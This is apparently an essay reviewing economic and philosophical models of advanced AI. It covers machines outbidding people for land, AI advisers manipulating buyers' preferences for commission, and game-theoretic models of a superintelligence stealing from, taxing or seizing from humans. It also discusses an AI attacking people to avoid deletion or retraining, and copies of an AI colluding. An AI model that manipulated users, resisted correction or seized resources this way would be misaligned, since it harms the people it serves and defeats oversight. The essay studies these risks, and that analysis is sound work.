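The main example is a farming economy, illustrated here with made-up numbers. A hundred people live on 200 fields. Each field yields one unit of food a year, which is what one person needs to survive, and takes up a quarter of one worker's time, so 50 workers can farm all of the land. Forty people own five fields each, and the other sixty own none.

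If all 100 people looked for work, there would be twice as many workers as the land could use. Competition would drive the wage to zero, and the landless could not eat. Landless people die until only 50 workers are left, the forty owners and ten landless people who earn just enough to live on. The owners eat 190 of the 200 units of food. Half the population has starved, although there was enough food for 200 people. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because the land can't yield more and feeding the other fifty would leave the owners with less.

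In this example, the deaths stop once workers are scarce enough to earn a living wage. If machines could do the same farm work for less than a unit of food per worker replaced, the wage would never rise that far. All sixty landless people would die, while the owners would still live well on their rent.

Coles and Hammond also compare remedies. In their example, sharing out the land would save everyone, as would taxing land rents and paying out the proceeds equally, though the tax would have to be 50 per cent. A food subsidy would save nobody. The land is already producing all it can, so the subsidy would raise the price producers receive, and the taxes needed to fund it would cancel that gain. This result depends on land and labour being needed in fixed proportions, but the example gives a reason to prefer giving people income or property over trying to make goods cheap, at least when many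 people have nothing to sell. Two of Korinek's proposals, a subsistence income and a reserve of property for humans, take the first approach.

### The theorems restated for autonomous AI

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the first welfare theorem for markets that include AI systems. Perrier gives each system one of four labels before trading starts. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses on someone else's behalf, and its own welfare doesn't count. An agent counts because it makes its own economic decisions, and a welfare subject counts on moral grounds such as consciousness. Perrier also adds rights over one's own choices to the list of goods.

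He then proves that the market outcome is efficient for everyone who counts if seven conditions hold. Several of them are familiar, such as the condition that nobody can influence prices. The less familiar ones are:

- Somebody has settled the labels, or a procedure for assigning them, in advance.
- Each AI delegate wants what its principal wants, or some arrangement makes it choose as if it did.
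- Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or wants without either paying compensation or being subject to rules.
- Buyers can verify the quality and origin of what they buy, and who is liable for it.

The proof is the four-step argument about Ann, applied to a longer list of goods. It is sound, but the result depends mostly on the conditions. They are sufficient for efficiency, but Perrier doesn't claim they are necessary. He also doesn't derive the labels, so in the economy where machines buy 90 units, we would have to decide whether the machines count before we could use his theorem to call the outcome efficient.

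His most practical result is a limit on how much a person can lose by letting an AI system do the shopping. Suppose the system's valuation of any affordable purchase is always within $5 of the buyer's own. At worst, it undervalues the best purchase by $5 and overvalues another by $5. It might then pick something worth $90 to the buyer over something worth $100, so the loss is at most $10, or twice the largest error. This is reassuring if the system makes small mistakes, but much less so if its aims are very different from the buyer's, because the limit grows with the size of the disagreement.

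In a companion paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) considers the second welfare theorem. He argues that the standard method of proof needs seven conditions to show that a government can reach its chosen outcome through transfers and trade, and can verify that it has done so. He doesn't show that these conditions are sufficient, or that no other method of proof could work. Some of the conditions follow almost directly from his definitions. For example, a government that has to verify the outcome needs a way to detect cheating.

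The condition about copying is more substantive. Suppose a government divides 100 units of output equally among all who count, who are 100 people and one AI system. The people receive about 99 units in total. If the system then makes 899 copies of itself and each copy counts, the people's total falls to 10 units and the AI systems receive the other 90 without having earned or stolen them. A government would need a rule about which copies count before it could redistribute output.

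The government bases its transfers on what people want on the day it announces them. If a seller changes those wants after people receive the money but before they spend it, the transfers can lead to a different outcome from the one the government planned.

Perrier also hypothesizes that a superintelligence might have superposed preferences, meaning that it acts on different wants in different settings and no single ranking fits all its choices. He borrows the word "superposed" from research on neural networks, which can store more features than they have dimensions, but he accepts that this ability doesn't show that the networks' preferences are inconsistent. Finding out whether present AI systems have consistent preferences requires experiments.

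### When an adviser shapes what people want

Suppose Ann can afford either a walking holiday or a gaming subscription, each costing $25. The holiday is worth $50 to her and the subscription $30, so she plans to take the holiday. She then spends months talking to an AI adviser that earns a commission on subscriptions. By the end, the holiday is worth $30 to her and the subscription $60, so she buys the subscription.

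Compared with going on holiday, she is $20 worse off by her old wants but $30 better off by her new ones. We can't tell from her purchase which measure is right, because it only reveals the wants she had when she made it. If sellers could choose their customers' wants, almost any outcome would be efficient by the wants customers ended up with. The first welfare theorem would still be valid, but we could no longer use it to judge whether the market had done people any good.

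Competition might make this worse. Suppose a firm can make customers value a subscription $30 more, either by spending $10 per customer to improve it or by spending $5 per customer to persuade them in conversation. A firm that only persuades can then undercut a firm that improves its product.

Not all persuasion is harmful in this way. If the adviser had truthfully told Ann that the footpaths were closed, her choice would have been a better guide to her welfare than before. Perrier makes a similar exception for changes of mind that come from a person's own learning or from public information. In practice, a long conversation usually mixes information with influence, and the two would be hard for an outsider to separate.

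Firms already use technology to influence what people choose. Perrier cites research on persuasive chatbots, AI systems that flatter their users, and dark patterns, which are website designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. People who choose differently after talking to a chatbot may only have learned something, so their choices alone don't show that their wants have changed.

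People's wants have never been independent of their surroundings. Parents, schools and advertisers all shape them, and welfare economics has still been useful. Independence was only ever an approximation, so the useful question is how much worse AI would make it.

There is reason to expect AI to make the problem of others shaping people's preferences much worse. Parents mostly shape a child's preferences before the child has money to spend, and they usually care how the child turns out. Advertisers want sales, but they have mostly shown the same message to millions of people, who could compare it with a rival's. A human salesman can adapt to each customer, but firms have to pay him by the hour, and he is rarely much more intelligent than his customers. An AI adviser could adapt to each customer at very little cost, and a superintelligent one might be more persuasive than any human. Societies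 have also restricted older forms of influence, and many countries ban tobacco advertising and limit advertising to children.

AI could also protect people. An adviser that worked only for Ann might warn her when another system was trying to change her mind, though she would have to trust that adviser. Perrier suggests taxing manipulation according to the harm it does. But to measure the harm to Ann, a regulator would first have to decide whether to judge it by her old wants or her new ones, which is the problem the tax was meant to solve.

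### Machines that multiply without wanting anything

Resources could also flow to machines even if nobody manipulates people and the machines don't want anything. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine copies its software onto every machine it builds. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how to divide a fixed supply of electricity among the machines.

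In the efficient outcome, each machine builds one replacement for itself and spends the rest of its output on goods for people. Now suppose a copying error produces a machine that builds 1.1 replacements. If nobody notices, its descendants multiply by 1.1 in every generation, and after 50 generations there are more than 100 for each one at the start. What happens next depends on what buyers can see:

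- If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that build too many copies can sell for so little that firms stop giving them enough electricity to spread. An efficient outcome can then be stable.
- If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faster-copying machines spread. The only stable outcome is one in which machines build nothing but machines and people consume nothing.
- If buyers have an imperfect measure of how many copies each machine has built, the only stable outcome is still zero consumption, however precise the measure is.

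An example makes the last, surprising result easier to follow. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards those limits. An efficient machine never gets a reading above 1.1, so buyers can safely destroy all the copies made by any machine that does. The results are as follows.

| Copies built | Chance of being caught | Growth per generation |
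|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |

Slightly greedy machines spread, and greedier ones die out. A more precise measure would only require the successful machines to be less greedy. Ely and Szentes call this a failure of the first welfare theorem. This failure fits Perrier's condition about verification, because good and bad machines sell at the same price.

The proof works only if the largest errors are extremely rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 per cent chance of catching the machine that builds 1.01 copies, and it would die out. Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single measurement. If they could pool the measurements of a thousand machines with the same software, they would soon notice a difference of 1 per cent.

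A more basic doubt is whether AI software spreads the way the model assumes. Today, developers install AI systems from a stored file, and they can check that a copy is exact without understanding how the system works. This check would catch the copying errors that Ely and Szentes describe, but it wouldn't help if AI systems designed their successors, because each new system would be meant to differ from the last. Their model is therefore more worrying for an economy in which AI does most AI research than for one in which firms only run many copies of an approved system. Even then, Ely and Szentes show only which outcomes are stable, not how long the economy would take to move from one to the other.

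### Whether superintelligence could be useless to people

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which agents much more powerful than humans bring humans no economic benefit, because the two groups never trade. This is the opposite of the usual conclusion about comparative advantage.

The model has a fixed amount of money, and each agent decides what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and what fraction on others'. Agents care only about their average benefit in the very long run. Suppose A and B spend everything on each other's products, so each holds half of the money on average. If A stops buying from B while B keeps buying from A, A eventually holds all the money. A then gets less benefit per dollar, because its own products are inferior, but it has twice as many dollars to spend. A will therefore keep trading only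 if B's products are at least twice as good per dollar as its own. The same applies to B.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two humans. They assume that every buyer benefits more from a dollar spent with either AI agent than from a dollar spent with either human. The AI agents therefore never buy from the humans. Any human who buys from an AI agent never gets that money back and ends up with none. So the humans buy only from themselves and each other.

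This result depends on the assumption that the benefit per dollar is fixed, so humans can't cut their prices. In the earlier example of research and cleaning, the person was worse than the machine at everything, but she could still offer to clean a room for less than it cost the machine. Cai and colleagues' assumption rules out such an offer. In 1752, David Hume described how prices adjust without that restriction. When money drains out of a country, its prices fall until foreigners start buying its goods again.

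Two other assumptions contribute to the same result. The first is that only the long run matters, so a patient in this model would refuse to spend her savings on a cure that only a superintelligence could provide, because she would be poor from then on. Cai and colleagues plan to study agents who also care about the near future. The second assumption is that the AI agents keep whatever they earn. If people owned them, the money would return as profit to people, who could spend it on AI products again.

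The conclusion could still be right for people who own nothing and whose work isn't worth hiring even for free. They couldn't buy anything from an AI system at any price above zero. In the model of Cai and colleagues, such people keep trading with one another as before, because nothing they need is scarce. In Korinek's model, they need land, and the machines can outbid them for it.

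## Property and contracts with a party too strong to punish

Most economic models assume that somebody punishes theft, so a machine that outbids people for land still has to pay for it. A thief who would gain $100 but has an even chance of paying a $300 fine loses $50 on average, so he does better to buy. If he could hide or resist arrest well enough to pay the fine only one time in ten, he would gain $70 on average. A superintelligence might almost never have to pay the fine. It might also win any fight over property with little loss, so it would have no reason to respect Sugden's rule of possession, which people follow because a challenger would lose more by fighting than by yielding.

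Hume doubted that rules of justice would arise between such unequal parties. But in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that self-interest could still restrain the stronger one. (He is not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's work.) He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In his example, it wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He starts with people who can punish the AI, then makes changes meant to leave them weaker and weaker.

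### Punishment that people would carry out

The AI first chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either let the matter go or pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by cutting its supply of electricity or compute. Thompson assumes that the punishment would be severe enough to make buying the better choice, so the outcome depends on whether people would carry it out. If the theft costs them $10 million and punishing it costs $4 million, they will punish. An AI that foresees this buys the zinc, even though it doesn't care about the law. If punishing the theft costs $15 million, people won't do it, so the AI steals the zinc.

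An AI could exploit this by stealing $3 million at a time. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would cost too much. But his model contains only one theft, and people who expected a hundred more would have good reason to punish the first, even at a loss.

### Rivals to flee to

Suppose that no government can punish an AI, but that several equally strong AIs each control their own territory, and people can move some of their production between them. Each AI can steal all the zinc in its territory, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people don't move production away. If it steals everything, people move production away for good and it collects less in every later year, so a patient AI skims. It never buys zinc, because it can get zinc by skimming without paying. Thompson calls this a "market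 for theft" and compares it to the competition between local governments for residents.

People gain from moving only if the rival takes less, and Thompson assumes that some rival will, perhaps because it needs less zinc. He also assumes that the AIs can't raid one another, and accepts that people would have no exit if the AIs colluded. Collusion would be easy if the rivals were copies of one system with the same goal, because they would in effect be one ruler with several territories.

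### Olson's encompassing interest

People who can't leave may still benefit if their ruler has what the American economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. His "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993) compares roving bandits with a bandit who settles in one place and monopolises theft there. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next one would take whatever he left. A settled bandit in effect owns a share of everything his subjects will produce, so he has reasons to leave them some of it.

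Suppose a territory would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces production by one unit. With a tax of 90 per cent, people produce 10 units and the ruler collects 9. With a tax of 50 per cent, they produce 50 and he collects 25, which is the most he can get. He would then build a road if it raised output by more than twice what it cost, because half of the increase would go to him.

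Thompson applies this idea to a single AI that nobody can punish or escape. If the AI taxes people, it collects *T* every year. If it seizes everything, it gets *S* in the first year but only *s* in each later year, because people stop producing much that they expect to lose. Writing *δ* for the AI's discount factor, we can find out when taxing is better:

1. Taxing for ever is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*).
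2. Seizing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).
3. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that taxing is at least as good if *T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*S* + *δs*.
4. Rearranging gives *δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | Seize |
| 0.6 | 100 | 115 | Seize |
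| 0.7 | 133 | 123 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | Tax |

The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet it easily, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He adds that trying to build AI that cares only about the short term might backfire. This warning is fair for an AI that already rules, which is the case his model assumes, but researchers propose short-term goals mainly to keep an AI from trying to gain such power.

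A long-lived AI may still have a low discount factor, because the factor also depends on what the AI could do with the resources in the meantime. If it could invest them in a stock of machines that grows by 45 per cent a year, the fastest rate in the earlier table, a unit received next year would be worth 1/1.45, or 0.69, today, which is barely above the threshold. If the stock doubled every year, the factor would be 0.5, and even an immortal AI would seize everything unless human output were growing about as fast.

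A ruler's insecurity has the same effect, as Olson pointed out about human autocrats. If a rival had a 20 per cent chance each year of capturing the territory, the factor of 0.69 would fall to 0.55. Rival AIs could therefore make people less safe by leading their present ruler to expect to lose them, though they could also make people safer by giving them somewhere else to go.

### When the AI could do better without people

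Thompson assumes that *T* is larger than *s*. He thinks of *s* as whatever is left to take once people have little reason to produce. But an AI that had seized the mines might run them itself, and *s* would then include what its own machines earned. He doesn't work through this possibility, but his formula makes it easy to test. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, the results are:

| Yearly gain after seizure (*s*) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
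|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 45 | None is high enough |

At 45, the formula gives 1.09, but a discount factor can't be more than 1, so no amount of patience on the AI's part would protect people. The more weight the AI gave to later years, the more it would prefer 45 units a year to 40.

Thompson cites comparative advantage as a reason to expect *T* to stay above *s*. The AI might leave the mining to people, use its own processing power for something like interstellar engineering, and tax what the people produce.

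Comparative advantage implies that human labour would be worth something to the AI, but not necessarily more than the resources people use. Once tractors arrived, for example, farm horses could still do useful work, but it was worth less than their upkeep. Suppose that the land and energy people live on would earn the AI 45 units a year, after paying for the machines to exploit them. If people mine and hand over 40 units a year, the AI would gain 5 units a year by taking the land and energy for itself, even though mining is still people's comparative advantage.

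The AI could also respond by raising the tax. If people would still work when they kept only 50 units out of 100, *T* would be 50 and the threshold would be 0.91. They would survive but be poorer. Thompson accepts that slavery fits his model too, since an owner who wants output has reason to feed and educate slaves. His claim is therefore about avoiding total ruin, and people could avoid that and still be very badly off.

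He suggests the AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax so people would invest more. Human rulers have done this, but their subjects could usually make trouble for a king who broke his word. People who couldn't punish the AI for stealing couldn't punish it for breaking a promise either. They would have to rely on its wish to keep their trust, which again depends on the AI's patience and on *T* staying above *s*.

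As AI improves, *s* will probably rise. A patient AI might tax people for decades and then find that it no longer needed them.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people. It has no reason to protect future output. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people can produce just enough to live on and offer to mine more only if the AI pays first. (He adapts this from Peter Leeson's model of trade between bandits and producers in precolonial Africa.)

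Suppose zinc bought this way would be worth 50 to the AI when it arrived, and ignoring people and working on something else would be worth 30 now. The AI will pay in advance if its discount factor for the waiting period is at least 30/50, or 0.6. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone to live at subsistence. It doesn't rob them in either case, because they have too little to be worth the trouble. This works without an organised strike because each person already has reason not to produce things the AI would steal.

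Thompson calls this the bleakest of his cases, but the payoffs in his model don't fit that description. People get the highest payoff in the model when the AI pays in advance, whereas they always lose something under the taxing AI. This is because he lets people refuse to produce in this case but gives them no choices in the previous one. If people under a taxing AI could also refuse to work, they might get better terms.

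The argument also relies on two limits that a very strong AI could probably get around. First, once people have mined the zinc, the AI could take it and take back its payment, unless people had already used the payment up, as they would with food or medicine. Second, the model lets the AI trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but not force them to work. If the AI could punish people for producing very little, their threat to do so would be much less useful.

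Thompson concludes that complete predation occurs only when people can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The test with *s* = 45 shows that impatience isn't necessary. He also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they can't pay if they own nothing the AI wants.

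### Delegating to an agent cleverer than its principal

People may voluntarily hand over control of their property long before any AI could take it by force. Economists measure part of the cost of delegation by the agency rent, which is what an agent earns, beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project worth 100 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the manager works hard, which costs him 6 in effort, and 50 per cent of the time if he doesn't. The owner sees only the result, so she offers a bonus *b* for success. He works hard if 0.8*b* − 6 ≥ 0.5*b*, so the bonus must be at least 20. He then expects to receive 16, which leaves him a rent of 10 after the cost of his effort. If the owner could fine him for failure, each unit of the fine would reduce the rent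 by one, and a fine of 10 would remove it, but an agent that nobody can punish keeps the full 10.

The owner still expects to keep 64 of the 80 units that the project is worth on average, and the manager would earn no more if he were smarter. Results like this led Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, to reject a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, some come to seek influence for its own sake, and people gradually lose control. Hanson read this as a claim that agency problems would become so severe that people would be worse off than without AI. He objected that the large literature on agency doesn't find that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Most of its models already assume perfectly rational agents, and these agents still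 earn only modest rents.

He also asks us to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child does better with more capable agents. This is often true, but mostly because the agents are watched by courts and relatives who are about as capable as they are. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, a capable man whose job was to protect him, took the throne, and Edward disappeared that summer.

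Carlier and Davidson's reply, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), argues that the literature offers little evidence either way. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it didn't. AI systems might collect ordinary rents, grow rich as a group, and later use their wealth to outcompete or fight people. Principal-agent models end when the agent is paid, so they don't cover what it does with the money. Hanson and Christiano disagree less about AI wealth than it seems, because Hanson also accepts that AI systems might come to own most capital if they could keep their earnings.

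Carlier and Davidson then searched extensively for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal. They talked to several contract theorists and found two papers. In most models, the principal also knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model in which the principal rewards a result without realising that the agent could reach it in a disastrous way. He suggested that economists rarely write such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption.

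Suppose the manager in the earlier example could also divert the project and keep 70 for himself. If nobody could punish him, the owner would have to offer a bonus of 95 to make honest work as attractive as diverting the project, and she would expect to keep only 4. If she hadn't thought of this possibility, she would offer 20 and lose everything. Intelligence didn't matter in the original example because the manager had only two options, but a cleverer agent can usually think of more.

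Hanson is right that the literature doesn't predict disaster, but most of its models couldn't predict one because they exclude the danger by assumption. The factors he lists as making delegation harder also have mixed implications for AI. Copies of one system might coordinate easily, which would make delegation harder, but they aren't unique and are easy to replace, which would make it easier. Carlier and Davidson note that cheap copying could increase competition and so reduce rents.

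Carlier and Davidson also discuss an objection by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, that nearly all of these models assume enforceable contracts. They reply that people would soon stop using AI systems that ignored their contracts, so contracts should be enforceable for as long as people use AI. This reply holds only if people can still switch the systems off when they discover a breach. Some contracts enforce themselves because both sides want to keep dealing with each other, but Carlier and Davidson doubt that a very powerful AI would gain much from dealing with people, since it could copy itself, coerce them or work with other AIs instead. If they are right, *s* would exceed *T* in Thompson's formula.

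Researchers still apply contract theory to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's instructions to a contract for peas with no provision for rotten ones. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have terms for much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. Both papers describe the problem well, but the theory's solutions are harder to apply to AI, because a court can fill a gap in a contract only if both sides will obey the court.

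### An AI that fears its own sub-agents

A superintelligence might have trouble controlling its agents too. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, builds an argument on this idea, using what economists call a jungle economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI in this economy wants to make paperclips and starts with no power. The argument has four steps:

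1. The AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks.
2. To gain the power to take things from others, it would therefore need a specialist in gaining power.
3. That specialist would be stronger than the AI that switched it on, and would want resources for gaining still more power.
4. It would take the paperclip AI's resources, and there would be no paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this never switches the specialist on.

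The paperclip AI would still use specialists in research, because they can't take its resources. It would have to get everything else by trading, so Gans concludes that it couldn't make people worse off. That conclusion goes too far even if the rest is right, since people without property can starve when richer buyers outbid them for land.

Gans raises two objections to his own result. The first is that the AI might be better than people at giving its specialists the right goals. He doubts this, because a specialist that wasn't certain it had finished its job would keep gathering power just in case. The second is that the AI might be able to improve itself without creating a separate agent, and he accepts that his result would then fail. Copying makes this second objection more serious, because an AI that copied itself with the same goal, and set the copy to work on gaining power, would have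 little reason to fear it. Thompson simply assumes a superintelligence strong enough to control its sub-agents.

The result also depends on the AI being sure that it would lose everything. Suppose it has 10 units of resources, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a specialist would stay loyal and bring it 1,000. The gamble is worth 50 units on average, so an AI with this little to lose would take it if it cared only about the expected number of paperclips.

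### Contract and property rights for AI

Gans notes that his conclusion fits proposals to stop AI systems from owning property. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue instead, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. Their reason is human safety, and it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

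They consider AI whose goals differ from people's and whose abilities are roughly human, or somewhat below or above. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals are wrong, the developer will want to delete or retrain it, and the state will take the developer's side. The AI therefore has reason to disable people before they disable it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which the AI's comes first:

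| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it if they can.

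A right not to be deleted can solve the problem only for some payoffs, and even then people would be tempted to withdraw it later, because everything the AI gains from it comes out of their share. Suppose people agree to exploit the AI without destroying it, and transfer *x* of their 5,000 to it. The AI prefers obeying to fighting if *x* is more than 1,000. People prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone if they keep more than 3,000, so *x* must be less than 2,000. A transfer of 1,500 satisfies both conditions. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *x* would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, so no such right could work.

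Contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for compute that it could use as it liked. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what the other had delivered and give nothing back, but a court that awards damages makes keeping the deal the better choice for both. Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small deals, which would make peace worth more than anything either side could seize. They don't suggest a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case.

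Suppose that each year of peace brings each side gains from trade worth 150, and that the discount factor is 0.95. The gains are then worth 150/0.05, or 3,000 in total, which raises the value of peace to 6,000 for each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade makes a peaceful outcome possible without ruling out the violent one. Which one happens depends on what each side expects, so peace would be a convention in the looser sense.

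With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If trade were worth 11,000 to each side, just over 10 per cent would be enough. So more trade makes peace easier to keep, even when trust is low. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could also help by giving everyone the same expectations.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that property would give an AI something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence, as they fine corporations. But with property rights, AI systems might come to own most capital, which worries Hanson, and in Korinek's model people die out when machines own the land. Salib and Goldstein answer that the rights they propose encourage peace strongly enough to reduce the danger overall, and that the law could also impose duties on AI, including limits on how it gains power. However, the more AI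 systems owned, the more people would gain by confiscating their property, so a promise to respect an AI's savings could become as hard to believe as a promise not to delete the AI.

Developers would also have reasons to object. A company spends billions on an AI system because it expects to own what the system produces. If the system could keep its earnings, the company would have less reason to build it, or would build a less capable one that didn't qualify for rights. Some people would welcome that. Legislatures would decide whether to grant the rights, under pressure from the companies that would lose money if they did.

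The proposal also works only if people have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than most people think. Thompson gives the same answer, and it has the same weakness here if the resources people live on would be worth more to the AI than their work.

Above all, a court must be able to collect damages from the AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that some future systems might be too powerful for any law to affect, and they limit their plan to AI that is dangerous but still weak enough to sue. If AI keeps improving, it may not stay weak enough for long. If both sides knew the year in which the AI would become too powerful for the court, people would have a reason to attack it the year before. The AI would foresee this and have a reason to attack a year before that, and so on back to the present. If nobody knows the date,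 and the chance of reaching it in any given year is small, both sides can expect enough future trade to make peace worthwhile.

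## Government and the social contract when rulers can do without the ruled

A court needs a government behind it to enforce a contract against a powerful party, and governments have always depended on the people they govern. Rulers need soldiers who obey orders and workers who produce something to tax. Social contract theorists add that a government needs people's agreement to be legitimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes the idea, the arrangements a society enforces are just or legitimate because everyone subject to them agrees to them, or would agree under fair conditions. Many of these theorists assume that the parties to the agreement are roughly equal in strength.

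AI could end this equality in two ways. An AI system could become stronger than everyone else put together, or a few people could command AI systems that do the work of soldiers, officials and workers. In the second case, humans would still be in charge, but most people might have no more say than if an AI ruled.

### Where political theorists assume rough equality

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from people's equality of ability. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. He thinks people are still more equal in mind than in body, because good judgement comes from experience, and everyone gets experience at the same rate. He then argues for government like this:

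1. People of about equal ability have about equal hopes of getting what they want.
2. If two of them want the same thing and can't both have it, they become enemies.
3. Each has reason to attack first, because nobody is strong enough to be safe by waiting.
4. The result is a war of everyone against everyone, which people can end only by agreeing to obey a common power.

An AI that learned from millions of conversations at once would gain experience much faster than any person, and it might have nothing to fear from plots. In the chapter of *Leviathan* called "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", Hobbes argues that people had to set up rulers by consent only because nobody was strong enough to rule without it. A man of "power irresistible" could have ruled everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes was writing about God, but by the same reasoning an irresistible AI would need no contract. People would keep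 the right to defend their lives, which Hobbes thought nobody could give up, but it would do them little good.

If a few people commanded the AI, they could still be killed, so they would at least need an agreement among themselves. They would need one with everyone else only if ordinary people could still plot or join forces against them. AI guards that were on duty at all hours and could read everyone's messages would make both much harder.

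In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own only what we let them keep. He compares this to how people treat animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted Europeans to think they stood in the same relation to those peoples, and to throw off justice and even humanity.

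If an AI were the stronger party, people would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures and could only hope for gentle treatment. Hume expected some gentleness from humans because he thought sympathy was part of human nature, but an AI would have sympathy only if its developers had managed to build it in. If a few people commanded the AI, they would be capable of sympathy, though Hume's colonial example suggests that sympathy wouldn't be enough. His example of women is more hopeful. He thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. Ordinary people might likewise win over some of the few who commanded the AI, but they would find it harder to divide copies of a single AI system.

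In an earlier essay, "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed because they outnumber their rulers. A Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to keep the good opinion of his guards. An emperor with AI guards would need the good opinion only of whoever could reprogram them.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the assumption its clearest statement. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he lists five facts about people that explain why all lasting legal systems have some rules in common, such as rules against violence:

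- People are vulnerable to attack.
- They are approximately equal. Nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, and even the strongest must sleep.
- They care about others, but only to a limited extent.
- Resources are limited.
- People's understanding and willpower are limited, so some of them will break rules that benefit everyone.

Hart accepted that these facts could have been different. An AI with backups around the world would be neither vulnerable nor equal to humans, so it would lack the usual reasons to accept limits on what it does to others. People would still need rules among themselves, because all five facts would remain true of them.

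Hart's account is less reassuring about a few people in command of AI. He points out that a legal system doesn't have to protect everyone, and that slave societies had law. But enough people must cooperate willingly that together they can coerce the rest. In the past that took a fairly large group, because people had to staff the courts and the army. If AI did this work, a few dozen people might be enough.

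In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls adopts Hume's circumstances of justice, the conditions under which rules of justice arise. Resources are moderately scarce, people have different aims, and their powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the others. But Rawls doesn't let strength influence what justice requires. He asks which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society, so the strong can't use their strength to bargain. He also denies that giving people what they can extract by threats is a conception of justice. On his view, people are entitled to equal justice because they can have a sense of justice and a view of what is good for them.

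If an AI could dominate everyone, Rawls's circumstances of justice would no longer hold, but people would still have everything he thinks entitles them to justice. He never considers such a case, so he doesn't say what would follow. His theory gives a clearer answer if a few people control AI. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that nobody behind the veil of ignorance would choose a future in which a small elite lives in luxury and everyone else lives in poverty and danger.

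### The reply that justice never depended on equal power

Many philosophers deny that justice depends on the balance of power. Immanuel Kant held that we must treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means. He wrote about rational beings in general, not just humans, so in his view an AI capable of moral reasoning would owe people respect however weak they were.

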